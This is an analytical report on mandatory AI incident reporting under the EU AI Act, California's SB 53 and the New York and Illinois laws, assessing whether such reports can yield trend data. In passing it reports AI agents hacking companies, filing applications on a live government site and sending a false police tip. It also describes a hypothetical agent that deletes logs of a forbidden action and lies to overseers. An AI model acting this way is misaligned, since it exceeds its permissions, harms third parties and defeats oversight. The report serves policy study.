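# Mandatory AI incident reports as a source of trend data

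## What an incident trend needs and which laws collect reports

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system has failed in a way that caused serious harm or created a serious danger. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have filed similar notices for decades, but the duty is new for AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines as failures that lead to any of a listed set of harms. California followed with SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models (roughly, the most advanced ones) to report a narrow set of "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's that take effect in January 2027.

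The first use of a report is to let an authority respond to the incident it describes. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), which introduced draft guidance on reporting, lists the aims of the duty to report as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer-term aim for SB 53, which is to generate evidence about AI risks as a basis for later policy.

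Several years of reports might also show whether failures of deployed AI are becoming rarer per unit of use and whether companies are finding and fixing them faster, which no single report can show. This would require failure counts and some measure of how much people use AI to calculate the failure rate, as well as dates to track how quickly companies respond. The number of failures could rise every year even as the rate fell and companies responded faster, if use grew faster than failures.

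### Why press reports cannot settle it

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how the main public collections of AI incidents work. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, filters them and publishes what remains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, started its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software crawls the web for news stories about incidents and classifies them.

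Both therefore include only incidents that somebody chose to publish. The number of entries each year depends on how many failures occurred, how many came to light, and how interested journalists were in AI at the time. An analyst who sees only the total cannot separate these factors.

Two cases from 2026 show how much incident data depends on publicity. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Without that enquiry, press-based collections might have missed the event. In October, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had strayed from a practice form to a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report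 Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A company that searches hard for its own failures and publishes them will add more entries than a company that does neither, even though it may well be the safer of the two.

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident". They also note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, that the database lacks support from industry and government, and that entries often omit information needed to learn from a failure. Such collections still show what kinds of failure occur, and they offer an independent check on official records. If an event covered by the law appears in the press but was never reported to the authority, that is evidence of under-reporting.

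A legal duty might do better because it fixes in advance who must report, which events count and how quickly the report must arrive. It can also cover failures inside a company that no journalist would hear about. But a duty does not guarantee a report. In 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. So OpenAI may have breached the Act, or the Act may not have required a report.

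Companies also have reasons to read the definitions narrowly. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Wei and Heim observe that in older industries, reporting systems that try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible are rare, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. Companies' willingness to report may change as regulators become stricter or more lenient, which would distort any trend in the counts.

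### What a usable series requires

Five things have to be in place before a sequence of counts can support a claim about safety.

The definition of a reportable incident must stay the same. If a legislature widens it, the count jumps even if the technology hasn't changed, and later figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Statisticians call this a series break. Readers can mistake an unmarked break for a trend, but a break does little damage if the authority announces its date and counts incidents under both definitions for a while.

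An incident trend needs at least a rough estimate of completeness, the share of qualifying events that companies actually report, but completeness need not be high. Wei and Heim give the example of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, where one study estimated that 91% reached the aviation regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database and added detail to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Such overlap is useful because, when two independent sources cover the same kind of event, the events that only one of them caught give a rough idea of how many both missed. No AI reporting regime has a comparable estimate of completeness.

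A trend also needs a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of AI activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as users, agent hours or deployed systems. Suppose 100 qualifying events occur in each of two years, and companies report 40% of them in the first year and 60% in the second. Reports to the authority rise by 50%, from 40 to 60, only because reporting is more complete. If AI agents also run three times as many hours in the second year, events per hour fall by two thirds.

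Each record needs more than one date. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. The failure went unnoticed for about two months, while notification took perhaps a week or two. A record with only the filing date would not show that most of the delay came before detection.

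California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the date of discovery, the date of repair or any measure of use. A company may give the two dates in its description or in an amended report, but without them nobody can calculate whether fixes are getting faster.

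Finally, the authority must publish at regular intervals and revise old figures as late reports come in. Otherwise the most recent period will always look better than it was. The way the authority assigns incidents to years can also distort the trend. California's annual report is to cover incidents that the state has reviewed since the previous report, so if the state fell behind on reviews one year and cleared the backlog the next, the figures would show a false surge in incidents.

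A series of incident counts is consistent if one regime counts the same things in the same way over time, so that its 2029 figure can be compared with its 2027 figure. It is comparable with another regime's series if both count alike, as California and New York would need to do for their figures to be compared. A regime can have either property without the other. Consistency matters most for judging whether failures are becoming rarer, so an odd definition kept unchanged for ten years is more useful than sensible definitions that keep changing.

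In November 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an expansion of safety incident reporting among them. If lawmakers adopt it, California's data from before and after the change will not be directly comparable, and this will happen within the first few years of reporting. Unless New York and Illinois make the same change, California's data will also become less comparable with theirs, which are the most similar to it.

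### Five regimes and their dates

The table lists the reporting regimes that matter for a trend, as of early December 2026. It omits China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content rather than safety failures. It also omits the US federal government. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for sharing information about incidents and near misses, which are events that caused no reportable harm but easily could have. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its test environment.

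| Regime | Who receives reports | Duty applies from | First expected statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | On paper, 2 August 2026; in practice, 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | No date in the AI Act |
| EU, systemic-risk models | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 (AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026) | No date in the AI Act |
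| California (SB 53) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 1 January 2026 | Annual report, due from 1 January 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Full-year figures possible from early 2028 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | Full-year figures possible from early 2028 |

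Two of these start dates need explaining, because published sources contradict each other.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass an agreed set of amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that these delayed enforcement until January 2027, and later summaries agree, among them *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which gives 1 January 2027. Articles that give a 2026 effective date describe the law before the amendments. One example is Palfreyman's *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (2026), which told in-house lawyers in January 2026 to prepare for that date. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of its provisions, though not the audit duties, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois and New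 York require reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European start date for reports on high-risk systems is harder to establish. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of these systems, which are used in fields the Act treats as sensitive, to report serious incidents, and it was to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. It postpones the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III to December 2027 and August 2028. Its list of postponed provisions does not include Article 73, because that article belongs to a later chapter. This is why artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, part of a widely used online copy of the Act, still showed 2 August 2026 in September.

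The reporting duty is formally in force, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which provider the duty could bind. Reports will therefore probably start to arrive in December 2027, and a lack of reports before then should not be taken as evidence that no incidents occurred.

Even then, the European series will start unevenly. The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. The duty will therefore cover few systems at first and more as companies replace old products, so the number of reported incidents could rise even if each system fails less often. The duty extends to regulated products in August 2028, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age. Analysts can already mark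 these dates as breaks in the series.

Member states are also unevenly prepared to collect reports. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that the Act requires, according to the trade outlet Forkast. In August, the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the Commission's guidance on serious incidents as a draft. If a country's authority opens late or interprets the definition of a serious incident strictly, a low count will be weak evidence about AI in that country.

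The reporting duties for systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models that the Act classes as capable enough to endanger society at large, have applied the longest, since 2 August 2025. Companies do file reports under them. OpenAI, for example, notified the AI Office after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the first year, however, the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained that power. A rise in reports after August 2026 could easily reflect companies' caution toward a regulator that can now fine them.

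As of December 2026, none of the five regimes had published a statistical series. Two had not started, one had in effect been postponed, and the AI Office had released no regular counts. California was the closest to publishing one. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through a Cal OES portal, but the page that hosts it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists no totals, and the law exempts individual reports from public records requests.

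Its first annual report may be very short. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share. A first figure at or near zero could reflect safe models, a narrow definition or companies that did not report, and readers could not tell which from the figure alone. No one can compare two years under one regime until the second annual report, and by then the expansion that California proposed in November may have changed which incidents are counted.

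## What EU law requires AI companies to report

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that develop such a system, or have one developed for them, and put it on the market under their own name. They report mostly to national authorities. Article 55 applies to providers of systemic-risk models, who report to the AI Office in Brussels. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident. Legislators wrote it for systems, and it doesn't fit models well.

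### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

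The harm must actually occur. A near miss does not qualify, however alarming it was.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) provides most of the detail about what these words mean. It uses a familiar legal test for causation, under which a failure caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The failure can cause the harm indirectly. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. The system's failure counts as a cause in both cases, even though a human made the final decision.

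The draft limits the link to harm that arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. It excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors. The provider will usually be the first to judge whether a failure was due to such an error, and if it decides so, it will not file a report.

The thresholds differ widely by type of harm. For health, a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a bodily function is enough. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The threshold for infrastructure is much stricter because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A one-day blackout in a city would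 probably not qualify unless it also killed or injured people.

The size of the European counts may well depend on how authorities interpret infringements of fundamental rights. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other three harms, but not for this one. Taken literally, it would require a report whenever an AI system unlawfully rejected a single job applicant. The European Commission has proposed a narrower reading in a draft, which would have providers report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). The draft gives no figure for "large scale". If one country's authority sets the threshold at 50 people and another at 5,000, their counts will differ even if the systems in both countries fail equally often.

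These thresholds are still provisional. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, in late September, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) predicted further changes because the draft contained numerous placeholders, and expected the final version to apply from August 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from the end of July, links to guidelines on several other parts of the Act but none on serious incidents. Changing the thresholds before the first reports would do little damage to the data, but changing them in 2029 would create a break in the series.

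### The objection that incidents have more than one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft assumes an incident involves one system failing once. They expect some of the worst failures to come from AI systems interacting with each other, or from many small events that add up. Their examples include the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes.

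The draft's causation test gives this objection force in some cases. Under the test, a provider must report harm only if it would not have occurred without the provider's AI system. Suppose that two AI agents from different providers help to run a power grid and react to each other in a way that destroys equipment. If the damage required both agents, both providers must report, and one event produces two reports. But if either agent alone would have done the same damage, neither was strictly necessary, and both providers could argue that they have nothing to report. Lawyers could contest this, because the test refers to the harm "in its concrete form", and two agents rarely destroy equipment in exactly the way that one would. Still, the same kind of event could enter the statistics twice or not at all.

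The article's other examples are less convincing as criticisms of the draft. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms responded to each other until prices rose, without any agreement between the sellers. No algorithm malfunctioned, and higher petrol prices are hard to fit into any of the four harms, so the gap (if it is one) is in the Act itself. They also cite a cyberattack in which hackers divided the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. The draft expressly leaves incidents with systemic-risk models to Article 55, so it does not cover that case. The Act also provides only for guidance "to facilitate compliance", although the article describes the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026.

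It is harder to answer their complaint that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society groups no way to report an incident. Without those reports, the count depends on what providers and their business customers notice and choose to classify as serious.

### When a report is due and who receives it

According to the text of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and in that case suspecting a link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states. A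 provider that needs more time may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

An event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so a provider could claim that it was not "aware" of a serious incident until it had worked out the cause. The reference to a reasonable likelihood of a causal link weakens that argument but does not rule it out. Two companies with identical failures might therefore start counting the 15 days at different times.

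The reporting period also starts when the provider becomes aware of the failure, not when the failure happens. A hiring tool could discriminate for a year and its provider could still report on time. Companies that monitor their products badly discover failures late or never, but can still meet their reporting deadlines.

Providers often learn of failures from deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, such as hospitals or employers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to report.

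Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. This is the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU law. Under the draft, if the provider does not know where the incident occurred, the report goes to the authority where the deployer's business is located. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it acts.

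The provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay. But until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. This rule is sensible for preserving evidence, but it means that the date of a repair partly reflects when the company notified the authorities.

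The Digital Omnibus added an exception to the rule that companies report to national authorities. Under the amended Article 75, a company reports to the AI Office instead if it builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model that it, or another company in the same corporate group, developed. The same applies to high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Companies still report to national authorities about systems built on their own models in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the courts.

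### Failures that other regulators will record

Many of the most serious physical harms will not appear in the Article 73 records. If diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the AI Act does not require a report of the death. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device rules. A count of Article 73 reports might therefore show no deaths from medical AI in a year when there were several.

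A similar exception applies where a provider is already subject to an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The Act and the draft guidance differ slightly on its scope. Under Article 73, the exception depends on which laws the individual provider must follow. The European Commission's draft guidance applies it to whole sectors. Because operators of water, gas, electricity and road networks already report disruptions under other laws, AI systems in those sectors would need an Article 73 report only for breaches of fundamental rights. One of the Commission's examples of such a breach is software that decides where to cut power during shortages and systematically chooses low-income areas.

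A software company might sell a control system to a water utility without itself being subject to the infrastructure laws. If the system wrecked a pumping station, the Act's wording would require the company to report the incident, but the draft would not. The Act would prevail in court, but companies may well follow the more lenient draft in the meantime. Few reports would then arrive under the two-day limit for critical infrastructure.

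Banks and insurers have their own duty to report technology failures, so the draft again limits their AI Act reports to fundamental rights. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft, and the European Union's Omnibus excluded machinery too. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028, including an equivalent reporting duty. But for toys and lifts, a provider may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law. Anyone who wants to know how often AI injures people in Europe will have to collect records from several regulators and remove the duplicates.

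### Which systems the duty reaches first

Article 73 is in force, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not, and observers disagree about whether providers must already report under it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* goes by the formal date. It records the duty as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2026 and describes the Omnibus as having brought it forward. The European Commission's press release mentions only the postponement of the high-risk rules.

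The second reading will probably prevail, because the Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A provider that reports nothing before December 2027 therefore has a strong defence.

The exemption can cover units sold after the reporting duty begins. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of each provision, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A company that sells its first unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without coming under the duty. Software changes often, so whether most AI products stay exempt will depend on which updates authorities regard as significant. Until that is clear, the number of systems covered by the early counts will be unknown.

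### An invented case: a biased hiring tool

Suppose an Irish company starts selling a CV-screening tool in January 2028, and employers in Spain, Poland and Italy buy it. On 1 March, the Spanish employer notices that the tool has rejected almost all applicants from one ethnic group, about 900 people.

Hiring is among the Act's listed uses and the tool reached the market after 2 December 2027, so it is a high-risk system. The relevant harm is a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, here the ban on employment discrimination. The European Commission's examples of reportable infringements include almost this exact case, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The 900 people affected would probably count as large scale. The employer's staff chose whom to hire, but they looked only at applicants the tool had passed, so the tool led to the harm indirectly, and an indirect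 link is enough.

The employer has until 2 March to inform the Irish provider and must also tell the Spanish authorities. On 6 March the provider's engineers reproduce the fault, which establishes the causal link, so the provider must report immediately. If the engineers had needed longer, the final deadline would have been 16 or 17 March, depending on whether the 15 days run from the employer's awareness or the provider's. The Act refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", and does not specify when the deployer's awareness applies.

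On 8 March the provider discovers that the tool has done the same thing in Poland and Italy. The case may now be a widespread infringement, because one operator is harming people through the same unlawful practice in three member states at the same time. If so, the provider has only until 10 March to report it. But a widespread infringement must harm the "collective interests" of individuals, and the draft's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. The interests of job applicants from one ethnic group might qualify, but a cautious provider would report within two days and let the authorities decide.

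The provider reports to the Spanish, Polish and Italian authorities because the incident occurred in all three countries. Each authority notifies the Commission and informs the national body that protects fundamental rights. One fault in one product has produced three provider reports and notices from up to three employers.

The reporting route depends on whose model the tool uses. If the Irish company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would have reported only to the AI Office. The AI Office would then have passed the information to the Irish authority because the company is based in Ireland, even though no applicant there was harmed. If the tool ran on another company's systemic-risk model, that company might have to send the AI Office its own report.

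### Systemic-risk models and the problem with the definition

The general-purpose models in question are those near the frontier. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk.

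Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days for these reports, which go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), mentions systems but not models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Under a strict reading, a model provider could argue that a failure of the model alone is not a serious incident until a system based on it has caused one of the four harms the article lists. A court might instead decide that the definition must extend to models, since Article 55 would otherwise have little effect. No ruling has settled the question.

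The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that the definition exists "only in relation to AI systems". For models, it refers readers to two other documents. The first is the Commission's guidelines for model providers, which explain how it applies the term. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that these guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The second is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance. Its ninth commitment on safety and security covers serious incidents.

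Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines in that commitment. The table compares them with the deadlines for high-risk systems.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
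| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | Complete report after an incomplete first one, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

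The most important difference is the five-day category, which covers cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Article 3(49) does not mention such events. Some would qualify anyway, for instance if a breach exposed personal data and so infringed people's rights. But a company whose model weights were stolen, with no further harm yet, could plausibly argue that the Act itself requires no report. It is also unclear whether the Act requires companies to report intrusions such as the one at Hugging Face.

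Signatories also have to search for incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a commitment to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and downstream developers clear ways to report failures to the company. This should make reporting more complete, but the number of reports may also rise for a while because companies have started looking.

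A different provision could make the counts too low. According to act legal, a company may group several similar incidents into one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The Commission's reporting template, published on 4 November 2025, could make the counts too high. Act legal finds that it lacks a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, so anyone counting reports could count one long-running incident many times. Analysts therefore have to count incidents rather than reports, and only the AI Office can identify incidents reliably.

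### Companies that did not sign

The code binds only the companies that sign it. As of late July 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment. Meta had not signed at all.

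A company that, like Meta, has not signed the Code of Practice must still obey Article 55 for any systemic-risk model it provides. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, and the European Commission expects non-signatories to submit a report on how they intend to comply. Such a company must report incidents "without undue delay", but it has not committed to the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, to monthly updates or to a final report within 60 days. It can also defend a narrower reading of what counts as a serious incident. If it files fewer reports than its competitors, the difference may therefore reflect its legal interpretation more than how its models behave.

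According to the Future of Life Institute, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Reports before the 2027 deadline mainly cover newer models, and any increase afterwards could come partly from older models newly subject to the rules. The effect may be small, since companies replace their leading models quickly, but analysts should mark the deadline in their trend data.

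### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out, the AI Office has been able to request documents from model providers, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The postponement of the high-risk rules does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

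Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before that date as very cooperative. Later in August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked all recipients about their obligations as providers of general-purpose models, and also asked those with systemic-risk models about Article 55. That article also covers model evaluations and cybersecurity, so the extra questions may not have been about incidents. Even so, a company that has to explain its compliance with Article 55 in writing has good reason to check whether it has overlooked any incidents.

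The AI Office has also opened three channels that could reveal missing reports. People who work with AI providers can use a whistleblower tool, companies that build products on someone else's model can report suspected violations by its provider, and anyone can use a complaint tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These channels partly address the criticism by Fernández Ashman and colleagues about third-party reporting, though the complaint tool does not cover the many high-risk systems under national supervision. All three are for alleged violations of the Act, so an outsider who sees an incident but doesn't know whether the provider has broken a rule may not think to use them.

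The AI Office has few staff to check reports. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. The AI Office may be able to follow up on the incidents that companies report, but it will struggle to find unreported ones.

### One file in Brussels and many in the member states

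The AI Office receives all the reports on systemic-risk models, which come from a small number of companies. It can interpret "serious incident" the same way for every company, ask for missing dates and recognise when two reports describe the same event. This makes a consistent, though short, data series possible. Because there are so few companies, the annual total could double if one provider interpreted its reporting duty more broadly.

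Reports on high-risk systems will be spread over 27 countries, and each country's authorities will have to decide what "large scale" means. The Commission should still receive a near-complete set, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident. But that duty exists so that authorities can alert each other. Article 73 does not require anyone to merge duplicates or publish totals, so three notifications about the Irish hiring tool would look like three incidents until someone compared them.

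The AI Office also receives reports on high-risk systems that companies build on their own models, so analysts will need to separate these from the reports on models under Article 55. They will also need to watch for changes in ownership. If a large model developer bought the Irish company and the hiring tool already ran on that developer's model, reports of future incidents with the tool would go to the AI Office. Reports to the Spanish, Polish and Italian authorities would fall, even if the tool kept rejecting the same applicants.

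## What California requires, and the state laws modelled on it

California's SB 53 avoids the main problem that Europe's definition creates for frontier companies, because it refers to models rather than to the products built on them. But it covers far fewer kinds of failure. The Irish company with the biased hiring tool would have nothing to report in California, because the law's list of harms does not include discrimination. Most deaths linked to AI would not be reportable either, because a death counts only if it results from stolen model weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe.

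### Which developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) selects companies by how much computing they use for training. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could fall under Europe's reporting duty but not California's.

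A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing on it. The second condition matters for companies that adapt other people's models. If a startup downloads a frontier model with public weights and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, the result may still be a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards the total. But the startup itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it probably has no duty to report.

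A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for not reporting. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

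A startup with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. If its revenue passes $500 million, it becomes liable to fines the following January and may start reporting more carefully for that reason alone.

The group of covered companies may also change. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Any change would require a new law.

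### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | Harm that must occur | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | The harm must result from the breach |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage (on the most natural reading) | A single incident, in which the model did one of three listed things |
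| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | The loss of control must cause the harm |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None | Not in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour; must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The figures for the second kind come from the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale. The model must also do at least one of these things:

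- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

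Any bodily injury is enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable, so one broken arm would qualify. Without an injury, the theft of even a company's most dangerous model is not reportable as a theft, whereas signatories of Europe's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. If thieves took the weights in March and used the model in September to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient died as a result, the theft would become a critical safety incident only in September. The report must give the date of the incident, but the law does not specify whether that means the date of the theft or of the death, so anyone using it to measure how quickly the company responded could be wrong by six months.

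SB 53 has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower chapter, which protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents. This definition includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage, and it covers foundation models below the compute threshold. It helps determine which employees are protected but does not widen what companies must report.

Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, so it is the most likely to produce reports in an ordinary year. It also depends most on the company's judgment. Suppose an internal coding agent deletes the logs of a forbidden action and tells its supervisors that it did nothing unusual. Although this is deception that subverts monitoring, and nobody was testing for it, the company must still decide whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The law sets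 no threshold for "materially", so one company might treat any concealment by a capable model as a warning while another sees a harmless shortcut.

The law doesn't define "loss of control" either. The phrase could mean that nobody can stop a model, or only that a model did something its developer had forbidden. The ambiguity matters less for now because the law requires an injury, and few events of either kind hurt anyone. If lawmakers removed that requirement, the number of reported incidents would depend largely on how the phrase was interpreted.

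### Deadlines and contents of a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, for example, and need not be Cal OES.

The text makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but it is unclear whether an urgent notice replaces the report to Cal OES or is required in addition to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the urgent notice as an alternative. A cautious company would file both, but if others file only the urgent notice, the most dangerous incidents may be missing from California's count.

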